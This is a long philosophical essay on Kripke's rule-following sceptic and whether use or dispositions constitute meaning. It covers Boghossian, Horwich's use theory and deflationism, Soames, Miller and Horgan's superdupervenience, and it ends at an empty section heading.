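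Boghossian reaches a similar conclusion from how people form beliefs. If Neil sees a currawong and believes it is a magpie, he may do so because he thinks that magpies look like that, that there are no other birds around, or that the Pope is always right and has called this one a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can lead to almost any belief. Conditions in which Neil applies "magpie" only to magpies would have to exclude every set of beliefs that could mislead him, and there are endlessly many. To exclude them without mentioning what they are about, the theorist would already need an account of what gives a belief its content.

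### Where the two conditions come from

Early in the book, Kripke sets two conditions on an answer to the sceptic, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes. The answer must say what fact about Jones's mental state constitutes his meaning plus and not quus. It must also show, in some sense, how Jones is justified in answering 125, because the fact must somehow "contain" directions for what he should do in each case.

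Two further conditions could lie behind this. The *reading-off condition* is that anyone who was told the base fact could tell from it what the word means. The *explanation condition* is that we must be able to explain why the base fact yields this meaning and no other. (Horwich rejects both.)

Kripke speaks of directions contained in the fact, which supports the reading-off condition. Miller and Boghossian both state the demand that way, but they want to read off which uses are *correct*. This makes little difference for "+", since someone who could tell the correct answer to every sum would know which function it was. It matters more for phrases like "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which may apply correctly to exactly the same animals and still differ in meaning.

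The story also supports the reading-off condition. Jones surveys all the facts and can't find one that makes "+" mean addition. We can conclude that no such fact exists only if he would recognise it when he came to it. Chalmers and Jackson apply much the same standard to water, and anyone who thinks it too strict there has a reason to doubt the sceptic's test for meaning.

Boghossian's argument about Neil also relies on a version of this condition. He takes a dispositional theorist to be looking for ideal conditions under which it is true *a priori* that Neil judges correctly. A theorist who expected to discover the link between use and meaning by investigation, as chemists discovered what water is, wouldn't accept that description of the project.

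The evidence for the explanation condition is less direct, and the best of it is Kripke's treatment of the proposal that meaning addition by "+" is a basic mental state. If someone tells me that Jones is in that state, I can immediately read off what he means, so Kripke's objection can't be that the state fails the reading-off condition. He complains that its nature is mysterious, and asks how any finite state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many answers and so resist being interpreted as meaning quus. That is closer to asking what it is to have a meaning at all than to asking why a given base fact yields addition, since this proposal has no base fact. Kripke doesn't say there that if some base fact did fix addition, we would have to reject it unless we could explain why it did.

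### Whether fixing one meaning is a separate demand

Even if we drop both conditions, a base fact still has to be enough for the meaning it constitutes. If two people could be alike in everything the base fact covers while one meant addition and the other meant quus, that fact wouldn't constitute either meaning. This requirement doesn't depend on what anyone can read off or explain. Past use fails it, since two pupils could have identical records for sums below 57 and yet have learned different functions. The objection from mistakes also survives, because a theory on which "horse" means *horse or cow* is wrong about "horse".

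The objection from finitude is harder to separate from the conditions. Jones's dispositions agree with both addition and skaddition, so they can't make him mean addition just by agreeing with it. This is a good argument against the view that people mean whatever function their answers match, but his dispositions might still settle what he means in some other way. To rule that out, the sceptic would need to show that someone could have exactly Jones's dispositions and mean skaddition. It isn't enough that he can describe such a person without contradiction, because people can also describe a glass of H2O that isn't water without contradiction, and on Kripke's own view there couldn't be one. (Scott Soames makes a reply of this kind.) If the sceptic says that Jones's case is different because nothing in his dispositions *shows* that he means addition, he is using the reading-off condition again.

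The demand that a base fact fix one meaning does not depend on the two conditions, and no theorist can reject it. However, the sceptic's argument that dispositions can't meet this demand depends at least partly on those conditions.

### Whether meaning is normative

Kripke has another objection to dispositions, which he seems to regard as the deepest. A disposition concerns what Jones *will* say, but if he means addition, then 125 is what he *should* say. Kripke says the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive". Ginsborg thinks that appealing to ideal conditions doesn't meet this objection, even if it deals with finitude and mistakes. When salt dissolves, it behaves as it would in ideal conditions, but nobody thinks it is behaving as it ought to.

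In *The Normativity of Meaning*, Liebesman examines a case that Kripke uses to support the objection. Suppose that Jones doesn't mean any function by "\*". If determinism is true, he would still give a definite answer to "68 \* 57", and it would be neither right nor wrong. Liebesman replies that Jones might be disposed to give no answer. We could instead imagine that Jones produces sums in response to "\*" because of a tic, or because somebody has trained him like one of Pavlov's dogs. A dispositional theorist can say that a tic isn't a *use* of a sign, but then has to say what use is without mentioning meaning.

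Boghossian thinks that the normativity of meaning is just a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things. Almost everyone accepts this, but many doubt that it implies anything about what people ought to do. Anandi Hattiangadi, in a 2007 passage that Liebesman quotes, compares meaning with the weather. Perhaps I ought to carry an umbrella when it rains, but a theory of rain doesn't have to account for that. I ought to carry one because it is raining *and* I don't want to get wet. Similarly, if "dog" means dog and I ought to speak truthfully, then I ought not to call a cat a dog. The premise that I ought to speak truthfully belongs to ethics, or to a theory of communication.

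It is also hard to say what the obligation would be. Nobody ought to apply "dog" to every dog, since nobody could. Daniel Whiting suggests that speakers *may* apply the word to something only if that thing is a dog. But if a villain will commit genocide unless I call a cat a dog, I ought to do it. Whiting's defenders reply that the rule still has some force but other considerations outweigh it. That reply seems hard to assess without settling whether meaning itself supplies any reasons.

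Hattiangadi's reply doesn't answer all of Kripke's objection, though. Even if correctness isn't a matter of obligation, a dispositional theory still has to explain what makes 125 the correct answer.

Ginsborg questions a different assumption, that Jones can be justified in saying 125 only if he has first established what he meant. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos from listening to other people, and who says "42" after "40". The child can't state a rule, but if someone suggests "43" she will insist that 42 comes next. Ginsborg thinks the child may be entitled to insist on this, and that Jones may likewise be entitled to say that 125 fits his earlier answers. On this view, his justification doesn't have to come from a fact about what he meant. But Ginsborg doesn't claim to reduce meaning to non-normative facts, since whether an answer fits the earlier ones is already a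 normative matter.

### Boghossian's verdict

Boghossian rejects dispositional theories because he thinks nobody can identify the dispositions that track correct use. He doesn't think that the normative character of meaning refutes such theories. A theorist who identified those dispositions, and described them without mentioning meaning, would still have to show that they amount to a standard people have reason to meet. Boghossian allows that an account of when a person's cognitive mechanisms are functioning properly might do that.

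He agrees with the sceptic that meaning doesn't reduce to dispositions, but he doesn't accept that there are no facts about meaning. If every claim of the form "this sentence means such-and-such" were false, no sentence would mean anything. But a sentence has to mean something to be false, so those claims can't all be false.

Kripke's own response, which he calls a sceptical solution, is that "Jones means addition" doesn't state a fact. We are entitled to say it when Jones's answers agree often enough with ours. Boghossian finds this unstable too. He argues that to say a meaningful sentence doesn't state a fact, one has to treat truth as a real property that some meaningful sentences aren't candidates for. But whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means. If there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about which sentences are true, and so truth isn't a real property.

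Boghossian thinks the sceptic's argument is weakest where it moves from "meaning doesn't reduce to anything else" to "there is no such thing as meaning". Kripke doesn't argue that only reducible facts are real, and his only objection to treating meaning something as a basic mental state is that it would be unlike other mental states. Boghossian therefore suggests that we accept the contents of thoughts as irreducible and explain the meanings of words partly in terms of them. No constitution fact would then link a thought's content to a base fact, so there would be no such fact to explain.

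This view makes it hard to see how content affects what people do. Neil reaches for his glass because he believes that there is wine in it. If what he believes is something over and above the physical facts, and those facts are enough to account for the movement of his arm, it is unclear what difference the belief's content makes. The reduction of water to H2O avoids this problem, because the water in a glass does nothing that the H2O doesn't do. Boghossian calls the problem about content the greatest difficulty for his view and says that it may eventually prove the view's undoing.

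## Horwich's reply that a meaning-constituting fact need only explain use

Boghossian gives up on reducing the contents of thoughts to anything more basic, and then struggles to explain how those contents affect what people do. Paul Horwich starts from the observation that people use a word as they do partly because of what it means, and proposes that its meaning consists in whatever explains that use. His theory, set out in *Meaning* (1998) and revised in *Reflections on Meaning* (2005), is the fullest defence of the idea that philosophers should treat meaning as chemists treat water.

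### One regularity for each word

People do countless things with the word "red". They say it of tomatoes, deny it of grass, and infer from "it's red" that a thing is coloured. Horwich claims that one regularity, or a small set of them, explains all the rest. This is the word's *basic use property*, and it concerns which sentences people accept and when. Speaks (2008), in *Horwich's use theory of meaning*, lists four examples:

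- "Red": people are disposed to accept "that is red" in response to the sort of visual experience that red surfaces normally produce.
- "And": people are disposed to infer "p and q" from "p" together with "q", and to infer "p" and "q" from "p and q".
- "True": people are disposed to accept, provisionally, every sentence of the form "'p' is true if and only if p", such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".
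- "Water": people accept "x is water if and only if x has the underlying nature of the stuff in our seas, rivers, etc."

The entry for "water" roughly restates Putnam's account of the word as a description of a sentence that people accept. It doesn't mention H2O. Horwich uses chemistry as an example of how one property constitutes another, not as part of what "water" means.

A basic use property explains the rest of a word's use only together with factors such as the laws of psychology, the circumstances, and the basic use properties of other words. For instance, people accept "if the mousepad is blue, it is coloured" because the circumstances in which they accept that something is blue are among those in which they accept that it is coloured. This explanation needs the basic use properties of both "blue" and "coloured".

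Horwich also needs acceptance to pass the test for a base fact. If accepting a sentence were a matter of believing what it means, his account of meaning would already rely on meaning. He therefore wants a notion of acceptance that he can describe without mentioning content. Devitt (2011), in *Deference and the Use Theory*, explains the mental version with the common image of believing something as having a sentence in one's "belief box". A sentence is in the box if it has a certain causal role, which is that the person reasons from it and acts on it, whatever it means.

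Horwich treats one regularity in a word's use as basic, which lets him answer an objection to use theories. Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore argued that if a word's meaning is its use, any discovery that leads people to affirm a new sentence changes the meanings of the words in it. Horwich replies that the meaning changes only if the basic regularity does. Hill (2011), in *Truth — Meaning — Reality, by Paul Horwich*, a review of a later collection of Horwich's essays, thinks this also helps with W. V. Quine's doubts about whether any sentence is true purely because of its meaning and so immune to revision. "Bachelors are unmarried men" can help to constitute the meaning of "bachelor" and still be open to revision, because it only needs to be part of the regularity that explains the rest of the word's use.

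### The parallel with water

Horwich gives seven arguments for the theory, and the main one compares meaning with water. It relies on a general rule, which Hill sets out, that whatever explains the characteristic symptoms or effects of a phenomenon constitutes that phenomenon. Horwich applies the rule to water and to meaning in the same way.

| | Water | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What we want an account of | Some stuff is water | A word means what it does |
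| The appearances | The stuff is clear, freezes in winter and boils at 100 °C | People accept certain sentences containing the word, and reject others, in certain circumstances |
| What investigators find | The stuff is H2O | The word has a certain basic use property |
| What the finding explains | How the stuff looks and behaves | The rest of the word's use |
| The conclusion | Being H2O constitutes being water | Having that basic use property constitutes having that meaning |

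Neither the account of water nor the account of meaning explains why the underlying property yields this particular liquid or this particular meaning. Hardly anyone finds the account of water incomplete for that reason, and Horwich thinks nobody is entitled to ask for such an explanation of meaning.

The rule is close to the principle about causal powers that Johnston used to argue that H2O constitutes water. It requires a theorist to explain the appearances of meaning but does not specify what those appearances are. Horwich takes them to be a word's uses, and someone who thinks they include more than use will want the explanation to cover the rest as well.

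*Horwich on Meaning and Use*, by Joel Katzav, explains why Horwich speaks of constitution here rather than identity. Suppose one word has the basic use property A, and another has A together with B. Since the second word also has A, the two words would mean the same if having A were the same as having the first word's meaning. Horwich therefore says that the first word's meaning is the property that all its uses stem from A. The second word lacks that property, because some of its uses stem from B.

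### Why he rejects the sceptic's two conditions

In *A Straight Solution to Kripke's Sceptical Paradox*, a chapter of *Meaning*, Horwich (1998) traces the sceptic's conclusion to the reading-off condition and the explanation condition. He thinks both are false and argues that, without them, nothing rules out genuine, empirical facts about what words mean.

Horwich's version of the reading-off condition requires that information about a single property reveal the meaning. Water is a good counterexample to this condition, since nobody can tell just from "this glass contains H2O" that the glass contains water. It is a less clear counterexample to the demand that all the base facts together reveal the meaning, which is closer to what Kripke's sceptic asks of Jones. Chalmers and Jackson think that all the base facts together do reveal the facts about water.

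Horwich has a more specific reason for rejecting the explanation condition. According to Katzav, he thinks that explaining why a basic use property constitutes one meaning, and not a slightly different one, would require a rule for deriving meanings from uses. One candidate is that a word means F if people are disposed to apply it to a thing when and only when the thing is clearly F. "Red" fits this rule, but "and" doesn't, because people don't apply "and" to anything. Horwich's theory doesn't imply that all words stand in a common non-semantic relation to what they stand for, so it supplies no such rule. Without one, he thinks, nobody can explain why the use of "red" yields exactly the meaning it does.

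Katzav sees a tension in Horwich's view, because if a disposition constitutes the meaning of "red", then surely facts about that disposition could help explain why "red" has the exact meaning it has. The disposition can explain why "red" means red, just as being H2O explains why the stuff in the glass is water. But Horwich says only that we can't explain why that disposition goes with that meaning. The two claims are compatible, in the way that a law of nature can explain an event even if nothing explains the law.

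The lack of a rule does make meaning look different from water, though. Putnam's formula for "water" works for other liquids too, since anyone can replace the sample in the glass with a sample of something else. Horwich could offer a formula of the same shape for words:

*w* means red if and only if SameUse(*w*, our word "red"),

where two words have the same use if they have the same basic use property. This formula works as well for "and" as it does for "red". But it only says which words share a meaning. Once we know that the liquid in the flask is the same liquid as the one in the lake, there is nothing more to find out about which liquid it is. If we learn that the German word "rot" has the same basic use property as "red", it still seems to be a further fact about both words that they apply to red things. Horwich needs to show that this fact is not one that the base fact has to explain.

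### The constitution fallacy

"'Dog' means dog" seems to report a relation between a word and either dogs or the property of being a dog. Many philosophers have inferred that whatever constitutes this fact must also relate the word to dogs. The relation might be that dogs cause people to say "dog", or would do so in ideal conditions. Horwich calls their inference the *constitution fallacy*. He thinks the fact that constitutes "x means F" needn't relate x to Fs.

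Facts about weight differ in structure from the facts that constitute them. "Jones weighs 80 kilograms" appears to relate Jones to the number 80, but nobody looks for a physical connection between them. The sentence is true because of how Jones behaves on a scale and the convention of using numbers to compare weights. Similarly, people's readiness to make certain inferences could give "and" its meaning without connecting it to any object or property that it stands for.

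One of Horwich's targets is Donald Davidson, who approached meaning through theories that yield a theorem for every sentence of a language, such as "'Dogs bark' is true if and only if dogs bark". Collins, in *Horwich's Sting*, thinks that the charge doesn't apply to Davidson, because Davidson doesn't analyse meaning and so makes no claim about what it consists in. This seems a fair defence of Davidson, but it doesn't help philosophers who do make such a claim, like Devitt. He holds that names and natural kind words get their meanings from causal links to the things they refer to, so on his view the base fact does connect the word with its object.

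But the charge of fallacy doesn't refute Devitt either. Even if Horwich is right that the base fact doesn't have to relate "dog" to dogs, it might still do so. Devitt can propose a causal relation as the best explanation of how people use "dog" and what they do when they think about dogs, without assuming that the meaning fact and the base fact must have the same form. The choice between Devitt's theory and Horwich's would then depend on which explains more.

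### Truth without a hidden nature

Horwich still has to account for the fact that "dog" is true of dogs. He does this with a *deflationary* view of truth, which denies that truth has an underlying nature for science or philosophy to discover. His version, called minimalism, says that our disposition to accept the instances of one schema accounts for our use of the concept:

The proposition that p is true just in case p.

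As Hill explains, Horwich adds a second schema for sentences, which says that if a sentence means that p, it is true just in case p. He treats single words in the same way, so the fact about "dog" needs only a short argument:

- "Dog" means dog.
- If a word means dog, then it is true of a thing if and only if that thing is a dog.
- So "dog" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is a dog.

The base fact is used in the first line. The second line is trivial and is the same on any theory of how "dog" gets its meaning. The argument therefore includes no reference to a causal relation between the word and dogs.

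Horwich can use the same kind of argument to explain why 125 is the *correct* answer to the sceptic's sum. If "+" means plus, then "68 + 57 = 125" means that 68 plus 57 is 125. The sentence is therefore true if and only if 68 plus 57 is 125, which it is. Like Hattiangadi, he thinks that the norm that people should accept such a sentence only if it is true does not come from the sentence's meaning. He holds that believing only what is true is desirable because it is useful.

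Deflationism also rules out the most familiar rival to a use theory, the view that a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it would be true. Vignolo (2008), in *Horwich and Miller on Dispositionalist Theories of Meaning*, gives a version of an old argument for this. To choose the right instances of the schema for a foreign language, we must know which of our own sentences mean the same as the foreign ones. If we explained sameness of meaning as sameness of truth conditions, we would need the notion of truth before we had introduced it. Horwich avoids this circularity by first explaining meaning in terms of use, then deriving truth conditions from meaning.

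Horwich thinks that the reading-off condition is appealing because of the opposite, *inflationary* picture, on which being true of something consists in some other relation R, perhaps a causal one. According to Vignolo, Horwich describes reading off as a process with three steps. We first assume that every predicate bears R to exactly the things it is true of, then work out from a particular predicate's use which things it bears R to, and finally conclude that these are the things it is true of. A deflationist rejects the first step, and so has no reason to expect that anyone could carry out the other two.

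### Two words with the same use

Horwich developed this diagnosis in a 1995 paper, *Meaning, Use and Truth*, where he aimed it at the following argument:

1. Whatever constitutes a word's meaning must determine its extension (the set of things that the word is true of).
2. The facts about how people use a word don't determine its extension.
3. So those facts don't constitute its meaning.

Horwich thinks that "determine" means different things in the two premises. He accepts the first premise in a weak sense, in which meaning determines extension if words with the same meaning always have the same extension. He also grants that use doesn't determine extension in a strong sense, which would require that we can infer a word's extension from its use by the three steps. But if the premises use different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

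To repair the argument, the sceptic would have to show that two words could have the same basic use and different extensions. Kripke seems to supply an example in his story of foreigners who use "quus" exactly as we use "plus", but whose word stands for a function that differs from addition for numbers too large for anyone to compute. Horwich asks what justifies the claim that their word stands for a different function. If the foreigners were disposed to give deviant answers for the huge numbers, their use would differ from ours. It would also differ if "quus" were short for a phrase containing a word for plus, because their use of "quus" would then depend on their use of that other word, and our use of "plus" has no such dependence. If neither is the case, Horwich sees no reason to say that "quus" has a deviant extension.

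Alexander Miller objected in *Horwich, Meaning and Kripke's Wittgenstein* (2000) that the sceptic doesn't need the strong sense. The sceptic need only demand that whatever makes a word mean one thing rule out its meaning something with a different extension. This demand doesn't presuppose an inflationary view of truth. Miller also thinks a word can be simple in form and complex in meaning, so "quus" might have no parts and still have the extension the sceptic describes.

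Vignolo agrees that the demand is neutral about truth, but he thinks Miller assumes what he needs to prove. A theorist who follows Horwich starts by asking whether the foreigners use "quus" as she uses "plus". They do, so the two words have the same meaning and, by the trivial schema, the same extension. She doesn't start by giving "quus" an extension and then checking it against the foreigners' dispositions.

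Someone who doubts that use constitutes meaning will also doubt the step from same use to same meaning. But Horwich has an independent argument for that step, based on the claim that basic use properties explain what people say. The sceptic has described a deviant word without giving any reason to think that there could be one.

Speaks raises a different difficulty by asking why we should suppose that the law governing our use of "+" involves sums rather than a deviant function that agrees with sums in every case that comes up. Horwich, unlike Jones, can appeal to simplicity here because he can say what each hypothesis is, namely that a certain law explains people's behaviour. Physicists often reject needlessly complicated laws without concluding that there is no fact about which law holds. But this answer works only if the law is a real one, and Horwich treats laws of use as idealised, so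 he still needs to say which idealisations count.

### Whether basic use properties explain use

The parallel with water fails if basic use properties don't explain how people use words. Miller doubted that they explain enough, because people also say "it's blue" of things in the dark and when they are lying. Katzav thinks Horwich can handle both cases. Horwich can restate the disposition to apply "blue" so that it covers things people believe would look clearly blue in good light. A liar wants to seem to be applying "blue" in the ordinary way, and the basic use property helps determine what would seem ordinary.

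In an example that Katzav reports from Schiffer's critical study, *Horwich on Meaning* (2000), a soprano warms up by singing "gaseous" ten times, and the word's meaning seems irrelevant. Schiffer concludes that Horwich must intend a basic use property to explain only why people *accept* sentences containing the word. Katzav prefers to say that the soprano isn't using "gaseous" at all, since she isn't expressing its meaning. He wants to keep the broader claim because people ordinarily take meanings to explain much more than acceptance.

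Katzav then argues that the broader claim is false. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off. A chemist who *conjectures* that there is phlogiston in a flask doesn't accept that there is. So Katzav denies that a property concerned with acceptance can explain the chemist's use of the word, and he says the same about guesses, jokes and flirtation. Treating conjecture as tentative acceptance won't help, because one can conjecture that the best available hypothesis is true while thinking it probably isn't. Horwich allows that people can understand "phlogiston" without accepting the theory, so long as they are committed to using the word in a certain way *if* they accept it. Katzav replies that this still describes what people do when they accept the theory, which differs from what they do when they conjecture.

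This objection seems too strong, and Katzav's own treatment of lying suggests an answer to it. The chemist who conjectures that there is phlogiston in the flask knows roughly what would lead him to accept that there is, and that knowledge affects which experiments he does next and when he gives up. The property concerned with acceptance doesn't explain why he is conjecturing, but Horwich never claimed that it explained anything by itself. Flirtation is a harder case, because what a person would accept may have little to do with what they say.

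Katzav also asks why properties concerned with acceptance should be special. For any word, we could also describe the conditions in which people use it to conjecture, to joke, and so on. Horwich can't say that acceptance is basic because it explains the uses that matter, if he picks out those uses as the ones that acceptance explains. Katzav thinks that if meaning consisted in all these properties together, something would have to coordinate them, and according to common sense the meaning does this. He concludes that if the meaning explains why people have these dispositions, the dispositions can't constitute it. Horwich could reply that a meaning explains most of a person's dispositions to use a word, but not the basic one. Similarly, being water explains why the stuff in the pan boils at 100 °C, but not why it is H2O.

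Mistakes cause a different problem, which Hill illustrates with an example about wolves. Suppose that a man exclaims "Wolf!" whenever his disposition to do so reaches a level of activation D. Seeing a wolf activates it to D. Seeing a coyote activates it only to D − X, which isn't enough. But a recent conversation about wolves adds X, so if he sees a coyote after such a conversation, the total is

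(D − X) + X = D,

and he exclaims "Wolf!" To explain *all* his uses of the word, we need the generalisation about coyotes as well as the one about wolves. If every generalisation we need helps to constitute the meaning, it is hard to see why "wolf" means *wolf* and not *wolf or coyote*. Hill argues that Horwich can't ignore the mistaken uses as bad data either, since he would need a theory of meaning to identify them as mistakes.

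Horwich calls error a "pseudo-problem" in the title of a chapter of *Reflections on Meaning*, where he argues against imposing this sort of explanatory requirement on a reduction of meaning. The comparison with water suggests a more direct reply. Chemists can attribute the taste of water to dissolved minerals without first deciding which taste is correct, because the same minerals affect other liquids too. Similarly, Hill points out that conversations prime people to misuse words in general, not just "wolf". The man's reaction to coyotes may also follow from his reaction to wolves and the fact that similar sights tend to trigger similar responses. If so, the generalisation about coyotes is not basic. But this reply depends on the psychology, because if the two reactions were independent, Horwich would have to count the reaction to coyotes as basic.

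Horwich's own account of "true" faces a similar test. Anil Gupta pointed out in 1993 that anyone who understands the word can see that every proposition of the form "if p then p" is true. On Horwich's view, understanding "true" means being disposed to accept particular instances of a schema, such as those about snow and grass. But no finite number of instances implies anything about every proposition, and nobody can go through infinitely many. Horwich replies that when people are disposed to accept each instance and can't conceive of an exception, they come to accept the generalisation. Hill objects that this would have to be a psychological law, and that Horwich hasn't described a process that would explain it and make the resulting belief rational. Horwich's theory allows him to use psychological laws, but until somebody supplies this one, the basic use property of "true" doesn't explain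 one of the main things people use the word for.

### Whether truth and reference are among the appearances

Even if basic use properties explained every sentence that people accept, Horwich's list of the appearances of meaning might still be too short. Devitt thinks that meanings explain the effects of beliefs as well as their causes. Someone who believes it is raining says "It's raining" and also takes an umbrella. Devitt notes that Horwich has moved in this direction, although Horwich still identifies meanings by their role in explaining why people accept sentences. A use theory can include this addition fairly easily, because taking an umbrella is also something people do.

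Reference is harder to add. Devitt thinks his theory and Horwich's are difficult to tell apart for a word like "bachelor". His says that the word refers to bachelors because people associate it with "unmarried man", and Horwich's says that people accept "A bachelor is an unmarried man". The theories differ over names. Horwich says that the basic feature of the use of "Aristotle" is a conditional readiness to accept "This is Aristotle" while pointing at Aristotle. Nobody alive can point at him, so Horwich has to let living speakers defer to others, and Devitt argues that he can't do this consistently. A causal theorist can say that "Aristotle" still refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects us to people who knew him.

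People also learn about the world from what others say. If a friend on the phone says "It's raining", I find out about the weather where she is. The truth of her sentence seems to explain this, which seems to be a reason to count truth among the appearances. A deflationist would say it is enough that she accepts "It's raining" only when it is raining. We can state that regularity, which connects her sentence with the weather, without mentioning truth, and the basic use property of the sentence may well explain it. Any other sentence can be treated the same way, but the explanation may be different each time, and Horwich sees no reason why all the explanations should involve a single relation.

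Hill thinks that deflationists must also explain the strong intuition that truth is correspondence with the facts. Horwich agrees that the proposition that Mars is red is true because Mars is red, but he denies that this requires a relation between the proposition and a further thing, the fact that Mars is red. Hill replies that we need such facts anyway to make sense of causes, so it is natural to ask whether true propositions correspond to them.

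Whether reference belongs among the appearances affects what would count as evidence for a theory of meaning. If it does, a theorist has to show how the base fact makes "dog" true of dogs, and a proposal that doesn't is as bad as a theory of water that can't explain boiling. If reference follows trivially from meaning, it can't help us choose between proposals, because someone who thought that the meaning of "dog" consisted in an entirely different pattern of use could use the same three-line argument to conclude that "dog" is true of dogs. Horwich would reject that proposal for failing to explain what people say, which he thinks is the only test it has to pass. But he also holds that words with the same basic use property *must* have the same meaning, and so must be true of the same things. His evidence for this necessary connection is that the basic use property explains what people say.

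## Whether a necessary link between use and meaning can be left unexplained

Horwich thinks that words with the same basic use must have the same meaning, but he also thinks that nobody can explain why a particular use yields a particular meaning. Scott Soames's *Skepticism about Meaning* (1997) contains an argument that would allow both claims to be true, though Soames's own target is Kripke's sceptic. Soames distinguishes two ways for one truth to follow from another. Q is a *necessary consequence* of P if there is no possible world where P is true and Q is false. It is an *a priori consequence* if someone who knew P could work out Q by reasoning alone. The argument then has four steps:

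1. If Jones meant anything by "+", what he meant is a necessary consequence of base facts about him, his surroundings and his community.
2. Necessary consequences need not be a priori consequences, as Kripke himself showed in *Naming and Necessity*.
3. The sceptic shows at most that what Jones meant is not an a priori consequence of the base facts.
4. So the sceptic has not shown that the base facts fail to fix what Jones meant.

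The sceptic can hardly object to the first step, because he insisted that base facts must settle what Jones meant. In a passage that Miller quotes, Soames agrees with the sceptic, provided that the relation is necessary consequence. The second step relies on Kripke's necessary a posteriori truths. *Kripke on Epistemic* (2023) gives the example that Greg Soames is not Brian Soames. If they are two people, they could not have been one, but someone who has only heard the names has to find out whether they are two.

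The third step is the charge, set out in Boghossian's *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (2015), that the sceptic uses "determine" in two senses. The sceptic says that either base facts determined what Jones meant or his meaning it was a primitive fact, and rejects both options. Soames allows that base facts don't determine meaning if "determine" requires an a priori consequence. But then a "primitive" fact is just one that nobody can analyse, and Kripke gives no reason to think that meaning addition isn't primitive in that way. If "determine" requires only a necessary consequence, meaning plausibly isn't primitive, but the sceptic has given no reason to deny that base facts determine it.

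Water supports the second step less well than it first appears to. Nobody can work out from "this glass contains H2O" alone that the glass contains water, but Soames is talking about all the base facts, and Chalmers and Jackson think those would be enough. Soames would need a case in which even the complete base facts necessitate something that nobody could derive from them. He suggests genes, which biologists identified with stretches of DNA, but he isn't certain, because "gene" may have an a priori definition that would make a derivation possible. He admits that "meaning" may have one too. If it does, the sceptic is still wrong, but because facts about meaning can be derived from the base facts.

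A necessary link would also fail to meet Kripke's other condition, that the fact show why Jones is *justified* in saying 125. The fact might concern Jones's neurons, about which he knows nothing. In the 2024 collection *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen reports that Gary Ebbs traces all the sceptic's rejections to this condition. On Ebbs's reading, Jones is warranted in asserting a sentence only if the facts that settle when it would be true are independent of his asserting it and constitute his grasp of what would make it true. Ebbs criticises this requirement, but someone who accepts it will think Soames has answered only half of the sceptic's challenge.

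### Whether Miller asks for an explanation or for evidence

Miller thinks that Soames has not answered even the first half. Jones's disposition to give sums in ideal conditions necessitates that he means addition only if those conditions exclude every rival meaning. Miller again asks how conditions stated without reference to meaning could do that, and he finds nothing in Soames to suggest that they could.

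The conditions don't have to exclude everyone Miller mentions. Someone who meant subtraction by "+" would answer 11 to "68 + 57", so he wouldn't be disposed to give sums. The theorist only has to exclude people who would give sums under those conditions but mean something else. One such person might mean subtraction but give sums as a joke, or to help a questioner who he thinks means addition. The theorist would have to exclude these people without mentioning what they think or intend, which is still very hard.

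Miller's conclusion is about whether we should be confident that the link holds, although "How could it?" sounds like a request for an explanation. We can have evidence for a necessary truth without being able to explain it. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, it is necessarily true. Computers have checked it for even numbers up to four quintillion, which most mathematicians regard as some evidence, but nobody knows why it would be true. So Miller could accept that the link between use and meaning has no known explanation and still ask Soames for evidence that there is a link.

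This seems a reasonable request, but it doesn't help the sceptic much. Soames concludes only that the sceptic hasn't shown that base facts leave meaning open, and it is the sceptic who claims that there is no fact about what Jones means. Miller's argument is about whether anyone can write down a suitable set of conditions, while Soames's claim is about all the base facts together, which nobody has to summarise. If the joker differs from an honest adder in some base fact, such as what he would do if the game stopped, those facts already distinguish the two.

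It is hard to say what would count as evidence that use necessitates meaning. We can't survey pairs of people who use a word in the same way and check whether they mean the same by it, because we normally find out what people mean from how they use their words. Chemists had a stronger case that water is H2O, because this explained water's observable properties. Someone who claims only that use necessitates meaning, without claiming that it explains anything, can't argue this way.

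### Horgan's demand

Many philosophers accept the link because of a general belief about the world. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, quotes Jerry Fodor's version of it. Fodor expects physicists to complete their list of the basic properties of things one day. Spin, charm and charge may be on the list, but being *about* something won't be, since "intentionality simply doesn't go that deep". Fodor concludes that if words and thoughts really are about things, this property must be identical with some other property, or perhaps supervene on others.

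Meaning *supervenes* on use if there can be no difference in meaning without some difference in use. In *From Supervenience to Superdupervenience* (1993), Terence Horgan argued that materialists who accept a claim like this must also explain why it holds, in terms that a materialist can accept. He called supervenience that can be explained in this way "superdupervenience". His argument draws on G. E. Moore, who held that goodness is not a natural property, but also that two things exactly alike in their natural properties must be equally good. Moore therefore accepted that goodness supervenes on natural properties, though nobody would call him a materialist about goodness. If this dependence is a basic fact that nothing in the physical world explains, then there is more to the world than materialists say.

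Horgan's example is liquidity. Physicists can explain why stuff with a certain molecular structure flows and takes the shape of its container. This also explains why the stuff is liquid, because being liquid is a matter of behaving like that.

Stephen Schiffer had made a related complaint in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987). He found it odd that philosophers who thought Moore's view of goodness mysterious used supervenience to make irreducible mental properties respectable. He thought this only added a second mystery to the first. Schiffer came to think that no correct theory says what meaning consists in, so he wasn't asking for a better account of the dependence.

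Horgan's demand also applies to some philosophers who don't try to reduce meaning. Olivia Sultanescu, another contributor to Verheggen's collection, thinks that we can explain what it is to use words meaningfully only by relying on the notion of meaningful use. Tana (2024), in a critical notice of the collection, objects that this leaves unanswered the original question of what makes it the case that someone means plus and not quus. Sultanescu could reply that the question can't be answered without relying on that notion. But if she also accepts that people who are physically alike in physically identical surroundings can't differ in what they mean, she accepts a necessary connection between physical facts and meaning, and Horgan would want to know why it holds.

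A philosopher who isn't a materialist can ignore Horgan. Even a materialist might say that explanations have to end somewhere, and Schaffer allows basic principles that link atoms to molecules. But Schaffer's rule for masses covers every molecule. If Horwich is right that no general rule takes us from uses to meanings, then treating the links as basic would mean accepting a separate unexplained necessity for "red", another for "and", and another for every other word, which is much harder to accept than one general rule.

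### Whether meaning theorists may claim an identity

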